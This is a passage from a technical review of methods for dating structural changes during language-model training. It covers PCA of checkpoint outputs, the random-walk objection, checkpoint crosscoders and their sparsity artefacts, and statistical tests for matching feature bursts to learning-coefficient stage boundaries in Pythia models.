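1. Choose a fixed set of inputs, run every checkpoint on them, and record all the outputs of each checkpoint as one long vector.
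2. Put these vectors side by side in a matrix, with one column per checkpoint.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the columns vary most, and keep the top three.
4. Plot each checkpoint's position along these components and smooth the points into a curve.
5. Look at the curve in three flat plots, one for each pair of components, and search for turning points.

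They look for two kinds of turning point. At a cusp, the curve stops and turns sharply. At a vertex, it briefly follows a nearly circular path around a fixed centre. For example, the curve (*t*, 1 − *t*²) has a vertex at *t* = 0. Its squared distance from (0, ½) is ¼ + *t*⁴, which hardly changes while *t* is small.

A turning point in one plot could easily be an accident of the projection, so Hoogland and colleagues count only steps at which all three plots show a cusp or vertex and the three centres fit together into a single point. They call this a form. Because the point corresponds to a specific set of outputs, they can inspect it for clues about what the model was learning.

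They chose this criterion because larger models don't seem to stop at saddle points. They hypothesize that a form marks a more local pause, where some simple rule can't improve the model's predictions any further on one part of the data. The model continues to improve on the rest, so the total loss keeps falling.

### Where the forms fell

| Model | LLC boundary (step) | Nearest form (step) |
|---|---|---|
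| Language | 900 | None |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | None |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | None |
| Regression | None | 168,900 |

Hoogland and colleagues regard five of the eight LLC boundaries as supported by a form. The forms are close to the boundaries in the language model but less so in the regression model, where the first form occurs at two and a half times the step number of its boundary. The form at step 168,900 falls inside stage LR4, and they suggest that it may divide the stage in two. They did not search for forms in LM5, so the method provides no evidence about that stage.

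The two language-model forms were interpreted by examining the most extreme output values at each. At the form near step 17,700, many of the high values occurred where the text repeats an earlier sequence, which is what an induction circuit predicts. This fits well with the end of LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed. At the form near step 7,000, high values tended to occur where the next token starts a new word, and low values where it continues the current one. This pattern has no obvious connection to the previous-token heads that began to strengthen around then. The first principal component also shows much the same pattern, so the pattern may reflect the main trend of the whole run more than anything particular to step 7,000.

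### The random-walk objection

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that PCA finds smooth, orderly curves in pure noise. They considered a random walk, in which each step is an independent random move, in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. After *t* of *n* steps, the walk's position along component *k* is proportional to

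(1/*k*) cos(π*kt*/*n*).

Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure produced by two regular oscillations. The share of the total variance that falls on component *k* is 6/(π²*k*²). The first three shares come very close to those of the language model:

| Source | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
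| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The fact that three components capture most of the variation is therefore not evidence that the language model developed along a simple path. Its changes were still not random, since its loss fell throughout.

Turning points arise in the same way. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola with its vertex halfway through the walk. The third plotted against the second has a vertex at the same moment, with the same centre. The third plotted against the first has no vertex, and its curve runs straight through that centre. An ideal random walk therefore fails to meet the definition of a form, but only because of this last plot.

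A random walk also passes one of the checks that Hoogland and colleagues used to confirm their forms, which was that each component is either momentarily stationary or close to the form's own coordinate. The random walk meets this condition exactly at its halfway point, whereas the language model met it only roughly, with values such as 109 against 99 and −31 against −21.

It is less clear how far the objection applies to real training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found a strong resemblance in the middle of training, except that the first component was larger because the network kept drifting in a consistent direction. But they analysed the network's parameters, while essential dynamics uses outputs.

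Hoogland and colleagues knew of the problem and proposed treating Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis. They simulated a random walk in 10,000 dimensions and plotted its components over time next to those of their models. The models' components resembled the walk's only during parts of training. This is some evidence of real structure, but comparing shapes doesn't show how often forms appear by chance.

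A better control would apply the whole procedure, including the smoothing, to many artificial runs. These could be made by taking the actual changes in output between neighbouring checkpoints, flipping the sign of each at random, and adding them up again. The resulting paths would have the same checkpoints and step sizes as the real run but no consistent direction. Other artificial runs should include a steady drift, since real training has one. If forms appeared near the LLC boundaries about as often in these runs as in the real one, the agreement in the table above would mean little.

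A simpler check is to remove the last third of the checkpoints and repeat the analysis. In a random walk, the turning point lies halfway through whatever portion one analyses, so it would move earlier, whereas a turning point that marks a real event should stay at the same training step. Changing the checkpoint spacing tests the same thing and also guards against a problem that Hoogland and colleagues describe, in which widely spaced checkpoints make a gentle turn look like a sharp corner. They believe this happened in the original study of induction heads, which plotted the same kind of path for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

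The retitled version of their paper keeps the LLC stages but drops essential dynamics, apparently without explanation, though it cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with this kind of tool. It also uses Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's result in a separate analysis of the language model's positional embeddings, whose principal components had come to look like Lissajous curves. The first component held 94.2% of the variance at step 6,400, far above the 61% expected of a random walk, and Hoogland and colleagues concluded that the embeddings lay roughly along a line. The 56% in the earlier analysis of the model's outputs is below the level expected of a random walk.

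### Paths with known landmarks

Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained several regression transformers, each on data with a different number of distinct tasks. They combined all the models' outputs in one matrix and applied PCA to it, which put the models' paths on shared axes.

Two ideal solutions provide reference points in this setting. Ridge regression works on new tasks, while a more specialised solution assumes that every task comes from the training set. With an intermediate number of training tasks, models first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

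The random-walk objection applies less to this use of PCA because the main finding doesn't depend on the shape of a projected curve. Carroll and colleagues also measured how far each model's outputs were from the two ideal solutions without reducing the outputs to a few components. This measurement requires knowing the ideal solutions in advance, which is possible for linear regression but not for most of what a language model learns.

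## Bursts of feature formation found with crosscoders

Crosscoders, sparse dictionaries shared between several sets of activations, are the usual way to find when features form during a training run. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare layers within a model and one model with another. Ge and colleagues adapted them to training checkpoints.

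### How a checkpoint crosscoder works

Take one token in its context, *x*. Running the same text through every checkpoint θ gives one activation vector a^θ(*x*) per checkpoint, all from the same layer. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, W_enc^θ, and the crosscoder adds up the encoded vectors to get a single list of feature strengths:

*f*(*x*) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(*x*) + b_enc).

The function σ sets weak values to zero. All checkpoints share this list, the code, so a feature keeps the same index throughout training. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the code:

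â^θ(*x*) = W_dec^θ *f*(*x*) + b_dec^θ.

Column *i* of W_dec^θ, written d_i^θ, is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint θ. Its length ‖d_i^θ‖ is the decoder norm. The direction and norm can both change over training, so a feature can rotate, strengthen or fade.

Training minimises

Σ_θ ‖a^θ(*x*) − â^θ(*x*)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i(*x*) ‖d_i^θ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues use Ω(*u*) = *u*, the L1 penalty. The penalty includes the decoder norm because training could otherwise lower it by making the code smaller and the decoders larger.

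A case with one feature shows why the norm of an absent feature goes to zero. Suppose the feature has strength 1 on some token, and the activations at one checkpoint really contain an amount *s* of it. With the L1 penalty, the best decoder norm *d* minimises (*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*, which gives

*d* = max(0, *s* − λ/2).

If the feature is absent, *s* is 0 and the formula gives a norm of zero, since any positive norm would add both error and penalty. But the formula also gives zero for a feature that is present with a strength below λ/2.

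The penalty adds up the norms one checkpoint at a time, which puts more pressure on small norms. Suppose a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at another. The second norm adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, the second norm would add only about 0.005, and there would be little pressure to remove it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the joined version doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

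Ge and colleagues changed both functions. Their σ is a JumpReLU, which removes any contribution below a learned threshold that accounts for the decoder norm at each checkpoint. Their Ω is tanh, which levels off at 1, so making a strong contribution stronger adds little penalty. They also add a penalty on features that are active very often. As a side effect, absent features keep small positive norms instead of exact zeros, so the first non-zero norm can't be used to date a feature's formation.

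### Emergence step and formation rate

The height of a decoder norm has no meaning by itself. He and colleagues point out that multiplying a feature's code by a constant and dividing all its decoders by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Only the shape of the curve over training is informative, so it is safer to divide each norm by the feature's own maximum:

ρ_i(*t*) = ‖d_i^t‖ / max_s ‖d_i^s‖.

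The emergence step of feature *i* is the first checkpoint at which ρ_i passes a stated threshold. In this invented example, one feature forms gradually and the other abruptly:

| Step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual feature, decoder norm | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradual feature, ρ | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
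| Abrupt feature, ρ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The gradual feature emerges at step 1,000 with a threshold of 0.1, at step 4,000 with 0.3 and at step 8,000 with 0.5. The abrupt feature emerges at step 4,000 with all three thresholds. Reporting emergence dates at several thresholds therefore shows how much each feature's date depends on the threshold.

Rescaling has its own drawback, since it makes a feature's date depend on later training. If the gradual feature's norm reached 1.20 by step 143,000, every value of ρ in its row would halve, and its date at a threshold of 0.3 would move from step 4,000 to step 8,000.

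The formation rate at checkpoint *t_k* is the number of features whose emergence step is *t_k*, divided by the distance from the previous checkpoint. A burst is a stretch where this rate is unusually high. Distance can be measured in steps or in doublings of the step number, and the choice can change where the burst appears. Suppose 300 features emerge between steps 512 and 1,000, and 300 more between steps 129,000 and 143,000. The early rate is about 29 times higher per step, but the late rate is more than six times higher per doubling.

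### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) fitted crosscoders to the output of a middle layer in Pythia-160M (layer 6) and Pythia-6.9B (layer 16), using 32 checkpoints and 800 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had between 6,144 and 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as sparse autoencoders fitted to that checkpoint alone.

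Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed before training, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Emergent features began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times afterwards, though some appeared only late in training. The time from first appearance to peak also varied widely, so some features formed gradually while others formed abruptly.

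The paper plots when features peak, which is later than when they emerge, and gives no formation rate in the sense used here. A result on persistence allows a rough estimate. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and most emergent features were present at more than 60% of checkpoints. If that is a share of all 32, it means at least 20 of them, and only 20 of the checkpoints fall at step 2,000 or later. Most emergent features must then have passed the threshold by step 2,000. (Their formula applies the threshold to the norm itself, although their plots show rescaled norms.)

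Feature directions also turned sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction afterwards was nearly at right angles to its direction before, and it rotated slowly from then on. However, a feature that is absent before step 1,000 has only a tiny decoder vector there, and the direction of such a vector means little. For emergent features, the turn may therefore be mostly a result of their emergence and add little evidence of its own.

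The third sign of a turning point is a measure of how much room the features take up. Ge and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature *i* at one checkpoint as

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²,

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two identical features have ½ each. In both models, the total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M with the largest dictionary, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues think that the initialisation features were compressed to make room for the emergent ones. They also found that the models had closely matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs early in training, which would explain how the loss could fall so fast before many features had formed.

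The results from the two models are not fully independent, because both models saw the same data in the same order. Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, the initial period in which the step size increases, also ends at step 1,430, as He and colleagues note. A burst caused by the warm-up would be real, but it might move or disappear under a different learning-rate schedule.

### What forms early and what forms late

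Ge and colleagues identified previous-token and induction features in Pythia-6.9B by applying fixed rules to the 20 passages on which each feature was most active. For a previous-token feature, the preceding token had to be the same at least 80% of the time, while the tokens on which the feature was active had to vary. An induction feature had to be active on the second [A] of a repeated [A][B] but not on the first, in at least 20 instances. The previous-token features began to appear around step 1,000, so the burst of feature formation overlaps with the first half of the induction circuit. The induction features, which are associated with the second half, formed mostly after step 10,000. A third group, features active throughout passages of a particular kind, formed over about the same period as the induction features.

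Complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). The ratings correlated with peak time at *r* = 0.309 (*p* = 0.002). Complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time, so it is a weak predictor of when any particular feature will form.

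They also tested whether the features affect the model's handling of subject–verb agreement. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three of the later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen of the top features destroyed performance on the task, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. On a harder task, working out which of two people receives an object, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features was not enough to preserve it.

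### Features that only seem to be new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make an old feature look new. The study compares the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, but both problems could arise between any two checkpoints.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty pushes the decoder norm to zero at a checkpoint where the feature is present but weak (*s* below λ/2 in the formula above). Suppose a feature's true strength at four checkpoints is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and λ is 0.4. The fitted norms are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.1 the emergence step moves from the first checkpoint to the third. Shrinkage could also produce a false burst. If activations grow overall between two checkpoints, many weak features can pass λ/2 together although none is new.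 Rescaling each checkpoint's activations to a common size before fitting would prevent this, and Lindsey and colleagues did the equivalent for the layers of a model.

In *latent decoupling*, a crosscoder represents one feature as two. The L1 penalty is the same for a feature that exists at steps 512 and 1,000 as for a pair of features with the same activity, one existing only at step 512 and the other only at step 1,000. If the crosscoder learns the pair, one feature will appear to vanish and another to form, even though nothing changed in the model.

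To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each feature *j* that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they asked how much of it was needed to explain the base model's activations h^base:

β_j^base = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖β f_j(*x*) d_j^chat − h^base(*x*)‖².

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and doing so on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

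The problems largely disappeared when they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise decoder norms. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch, so a redundant pair takes up two places instead of one. They confirmed the improvement by adding features supposedly exclusive to the chat model to the base model's activations, then running the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens examined, while adding the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

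BatchTopK may work less well when two models differ only slightly, as neighbouring late checkpoints do. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow behaviour. The paper's crosscoder, which is designed to detect small differences, found a feature that affected the behaviour in all ten models, while two BatchTopK baselines found one in only four.

Ge and colleagues used tanh instead of L1, which is only a partial fix. Near zero, tanh is as steep as L1, so in the one-feature case (with their λ of 0.3) the penalty still pushes any strength below λ/2 to zero. They also sum the penalty over checkpoints, so it is still no larger for a redundant pair than for a single feature.

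They did check the decoder norms in another way, by training a linear classifier at every checkpoint, for each feature in their smallest dictionary, to predict from the activations whether the feature was active. The classifier's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so the norm was usually low where the feature couldn't be read linearly from the activations. This is good evidence that most of the dates are not artefacts, at least for that dictionary. For pretraining checkpoints, it is also a better check than Latent Scaling in its original form, because the classifier can use any direction. Latent Scaling tests only the feature's later direction, so it would miss a feature that was already present but pointed elsewhere.

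### Dictionary size and the choice of checkpoints

Ge and colleagues found that wide dictionaries split features over time. In the largest Pythia-160M dictionary, three features were active on long passages with repeated text, and all three contributed to the induction task. Each existed for one continuous period, and the periods didn't overlap. Larger dictionaries had more of these features in total, but nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one, regardless of dictionary size.

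Dating those features separately would give several formation dates for something that had existed since about step 2,000. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to very frequently active features. But it affected induction, and some of the late dates for induction features in Pythia-6.9B could reflect refinements of an existing feature. Ge and colleagues found these cases by grouping features with similar directions. Doing the same before dating features would help distinguish new features from refinements.

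Small dictionaries have a different problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data whenever the dictionary was too small to hold all the true features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to reduce one model's error by more to be included.

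The same competition could distort the formation dates found with a checkpoint crosscoder. On the grid Ge and colleagues used, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts can reduce the error at 21 checkpoints, but one that forms at step 100,000 can do so at only about four. A dictionary of limited size will therefore favour the early feature, which could exaggerate a burst near step 1,000 relative to later ones. Using more late checkpoints, or giving them more weight in the loss, would show how large this effect is.

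Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalising them only 10–20% as much as the rest. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) similarly changes the crosscoder's design to isolate features exclusive to one model. Both methods are for comparing two models, but a feature that appears partway through 32 checkpoints is neither shared by all of them nor exclusive to one.

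Some results depend more on the choice of dictionary than others. In crosscoders fitted to Pythia's unembedding, He and colleagues found that the median step at which features peaked ranged from 0 to 8,000 depending on the settings, but the main reorganisation fell in the same early window in 20 of 21 dictionaries.

Other kinds of dictionary can give very different dates for feature formation. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder only to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and the largest rise, of 55.9 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000. The model and the inputs (exam questions) differed from those of Ge and colleagues, but the method alone could explain much of the delay. If features keep rotating after they form,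 a dictionary of their final directions will detect them only once they are close to those directions.

Fitting a new dictionary at every checkpoint avoids that problem. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does this and matches features between neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they activate on the same samples. A feature without a match counts as newly born or dead. Because separately fitted dictionaries match only partly, this method would find births even if the model hadn't changed. Refitting each checkpoint with a second random seed would give a baseline to subtract. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, building a continuous series of sparse autoencoders across checkpoints.

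### Features in untrained networks

A feature can have a clear description even if it isn't something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions of them with random parameters. A language model described a sample of features from each, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. They were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

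Random networks can have describable features because their activations still depend on the input token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones, so most features in the random models seemed to respond to one or a few tokens.

This fits the initialisation features of Ge and colleagues, so their number is not evidence of learning. Emergent features are less open to the objection, since their decoder norms are low at step 0. The objection could still apply to a decoupled pair, if a feature for some token faded early in training and another feature for the same token replaced it near step 1,000. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and measures of how abstract features are. For a burst, one could count only the emergent features whose activity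 is spread over many tokens and check whether the count still rises near step 1,000.

### What a middle layer leaves out

A crosscoder fitted to a middle layer can't detect anything that happens only in later layers. To see whether the choice of layer mattered, Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Most middle layers showed the same pattern as layer 6, but in the first two layers most features were present from the start. The turning point therefore isn't specific to layer 6, although averaging over all layers would make it look weaker.

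Changes in attention are harder to detect with crosscoders. The residual stream contains a head's output but not its attention pattern. If a head began to attend to a different position that held the same information, its attention pattern would change but its output would not, so a crosscoder would miss the change. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, which can't capture the computation done by attention. They suggest fitting separate crosscoders to the outputs of attention layers, or treating the attention pattern on each prompt as given. To date changes in attention, it is simpler to measure attention patterns directly at the same checkpoints, as Hoogland and colleagues did for the previous-token and induction heads.

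## When two dates count as a match

A stage boundary is a plateau where the LLC curve briefly stops changing. If changes in the LLC come from new structure, features should form mostly between boundaries, and formation should slow at them. This is the prediction to test. It is easily confused with the looser idea that bursts of feature formation coincide with stage boundaries, which predicts nearly the opposite.

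Hoogland and colleagues contrast their focus on change within a stage with bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how systems switch between states, which concentrates on degeneracy at the boundaries. Loss curves give some independent support. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies models that must infer from a sequence how each token depends on the few tokens before it. When the rule involved the previous three tokens, the test loss plateaued at the levels of simpler estimators that use fewer tokens. The paper shows that these simpler solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. The model seems to stay near one finished solution during each plateau and learn the next between plateaus.

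The prediction could still fail even if structure does drive the LLC. At a peak or trough, one part of the model may be adding complexity while another loses it, so the LLC stays flat during rapid change. In the small language model, the previous-token heads strengthened from step 6,500 to step 17,000, a period that includes the trough at step 8,500. Pauses in a steadily rising curve are therefore better test cases. A stage can also pass without a burst if the dictionary doesn't capture its structure. The small language model's LLC rose most in LM1, when the model learned bigram statistics. In the Pythia models that Ge and colleagues studied, this kind of learning came before most middle-layer features formed, so a middle-layer crosscoder might detect very little in a stage like LM1.

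### Dates as intervals

No public Pythia checkpoint lies between steps 512 and 1,000, so an LLC boundary in that gap is at least as uncertain as a feature's emergence step. Smoothing adds to the uncertainty. If a Pythia model had a boundary at step 900 and a burst at step 600, we could not tell from the checkpoints which came first.

Later in training, the choice of checkpoints limits how precisely a feature can be dated. A crosscoder's memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so Ge and colleagues used only 32, with the last eight spaced nearly 14,000 steps apart. Wide gaps may also affect the dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports more dead features (ones that never activate) and slightly worse reconstruction when the checkpoints are further apart in training.

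Widely spaced checkpoints are good enough to separate events that are far apart. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters at ten checkpoints each. On one training dataset, it found two transitions where there was supposed to be a single "induction phase transition". The induction circuit had formed by 20–25 billion tokens. Attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, formed after 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If the two events had been treated as one transition, an LLC boundary near either could have been counted as a match.

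How close two dates are also depends on whether the distance is measured in steps or in log time. In the regression model, the first essential-dynamics form is closer to its LLC boundary in steps than the third is to its own (1,500 against 19,900), but further away in log time (a factor of 2.5 against 1.19). Since the boundary procedure uses log time, formation rates and tolerances should use it too.

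### Trends and warm-up

Two records can agree because something else drives both. Over most of a run the LLC rises and features accumulate, so the two curves will correlate even if no feature affects the LLC. Comparing rates of change instead of levels removes much of this effect.

Learning-rate warm-up, which ends at step 1,430 in Pythia, is harder to rule out. A rising learning rate speeds up change throughout the model, so the end of warm-up could affect both how quickly the LLC changes and how quickly features form, at the same step in every Pythia size.

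### How often chance produces a match

The last ten doublings of a Pythia run go from about step 140 to step 143,000. If the LLC gives five well-separated boundaries in that range, and a burst matches when it falls within a quarter of a doubling of a boundary, the matching zones cover 2.5 of the ten doublings. A burst placed at random in log time then has a 25% chance of matching.

| Tolerance on each side | One random burst matches | At least two of three match | All three match |
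|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 doubling (factor 1.09) | 12.5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1/4 doubling (factor 1.19) | 25% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1/2 doubling (factor 1.41) | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 doubling (factor 2) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Steps 512 and 1,000 are almost a doubling apart, so any date between them is uncertain by about half a doubling each way. A match within that tolerance provides no useful information.

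Counting bursts is also a poor way to test whether they tend to occur away from boundaries, since random bursts usually do too. With a tolerance of a quarter of a doubling, each random burst misses all five boundaries 75% of the time, so the probability that every burst misses by chance falls below 5% only with 11 or more bursts. The formation rate over the whole run is a better measure, but many features form together, so treating thousands of features as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

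A circular-shift null avoids this problem. It shifts the formation-rate record along the time axis by a random amount, wraps whatever runs off the end back to the beginning, and recalculates the agreement with the LLC record. Repeating this shows how much agreement arises when the bursts keep their size and width but occur at random times. If the checkpoint grid is uneven, the rates should first be put on an evenly spaced log-time axis. Otherwise, a change measured over a long gap between checkpoints could be shifted onto a short one.

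With 32 checkpoints there are 31 intervals and only 30 ways to shift one record against another, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/31, or about 0.03. Shifting removes agreement that comes from a shared cause, such as warm-up, so a low *p*-value is evidence against chance but doesn't rule out a shared cause.

### A test on the unembedding

He et al. provide a model for this kind of test, although they did not measure the LLC. They fitted their crosscoder to the unembedding matrix instead of activations. Each token has one row in this matrix, and a feature corresponds to a group of tokens whose rows move in a common direction across the 32 checkpoints. Fitting the crosscoder this way requires no text and covers the whole vocabulary. They centred and rescaled the rows at each checkpoint, which removes growth shared by the whole matrix.

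To find when the matrix changed most, they measured six things between neighbouring checkpoints:

- how much the decoder norms changed
- how much the features' activation rates changed
- how far the feature directions rotated
- how far the directions moved relative to their final ones
- how much the list of strongest features changed
- how many features reached their peak

They summed each measure over windows spanning a factor of about 3.2 in training steps and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The reorganisation score is the geometric mean of the six rescaled measures, so a window scores highly only if all six are substantial. For the null, they shifted the six records independently, 200 times, and selected the window that stood out most from the shifted versions. They applied the method to three Pythia models and to OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different architecture, tokenizer and training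 recipe.

| Model | Selected window (steps) | Share of training | *p* | Resamples selecting it, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 370 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 283 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 | 222 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% | 0.12 | 399 |

With 200 shifts, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.005. The *p*-values appear not to account for the selection of each window from 24 overlapping ones, which would matter most for Pythia-6.9B. A date can be stable without being statistically significant. For OLMo, nearly every resample of the features selected the same window, but the six measures could still have coincided there by chance.

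The window doesn't coincide with a burst of feature formation either, since at most 2% of the Pythia features peaked inside it. Most peaked between steps 16 and 128 or much later, and the early ones decayed during the window. The turning point in the middle-layer crosscoders of Ge and colleagues falls at about the same time, but it marks a different event, when most features begin to form.

The choice of checkpoints also matters here. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

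In a separate check without a dictionary, He and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 35 word categories, such as animals, from the unembedding rows of Pythia-160M. The resulting dates were slightly earlier. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000.

### Moving the date

He and colleagues also tested whether training settings could change these dates. They trained four 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, varying only the unembedding's learning rate or the length of the warm-up.

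| Training setting | Median step at which features peaked | Step of largest change in decoder norms |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 |
| Unembedding learning rate × 4 | 32 | 512 |
| Warm-up halved, from 1,430 to 715 steps | 64 | 1,024 |

In one of the three baseline dictionaries, the largest change came at step 2,048 instead. The dates moved by a factor of four, but the models ended up predicting text almost equally well, with final losses within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting had only one training run, and the unembedding held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

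The warm-up result is weak evidence, and warm-up remains a possible cause of a burst near step 1,000. Each fourfold increase in the unembedding's learning rate moved the dates by one checkpoint. Halving the warm-up only doubles the learning rate during the first 715 steps, so a similar response would move the dates by about half a checkpoint. The spacing between checkpoints could easily hide a shift that small. The shorter warm-up did speed up some part of training, since the loss at step 1,024 was 0.52 nats lower.

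### Hidden states ahead of outputs

He et al. measured how far a model's outputs lag behind the information it contains. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's final vector whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and compared the probe's accuracy with how often the model preferred the right verb. For prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", the probe was 93% accurate on Pythia-6.9B at step 512, while the model's verb preference was at chance. Substituting unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints didn't help. By step 2,000 both were at ceiling.

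The model's outputs had already improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the lag may have been anywhere from a few steps to several hundred. The lag was much longer for sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes". On these, the probe for Pythia-1B was at ceiling by step 512, but the model chose the right verb only 22% of the time at that step, 55% at step 2,000 and 79% at the end of training.

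A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. On some tasks, probes are also accurate before any training. When identifying which of two people receives an object, the probe was 93% accurate at step 0 in Pythia-6.9B, so its early lead on that task is not evidence of learning.

Dating stages by behaviour can therefore place them too late, especially early in training. This applies to the bigram and in-context learning scores that Hoogland and colleagues used to interpret their stages, but not to their attention scores, which don't pass through the unembedding. The same applies to the LLC, because the loss depends on the outputs. If the unembedding can't yet use a representation, changing the parameters that build it will have little effect on the loss, so the LLC probably won't reflect them. Middle-layer features might then form somewhat before the LLC rises, even if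 they cause the rise. A short lead like this early in training shouldn't count as disagreement.

### Sharp changes from smooth parts

The loss can drop suddenly even if no component is learned suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two-layer transformers that had to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, then an unlabelled example of one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label. The loss stayed for a long time at the level of guessing between the two labels, then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

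To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit, fixing some of its computations at their ideal values from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest. The drop remained when they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern. It was sharper when they supplied the whole first-layer computation, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly from the start when the model had to learn only copying, and it was also much smoother when the model had to learn only the induction head's matching step. They concluded that the sudden drop came mainly from the interaction of the previous-token computation, matching and copying.

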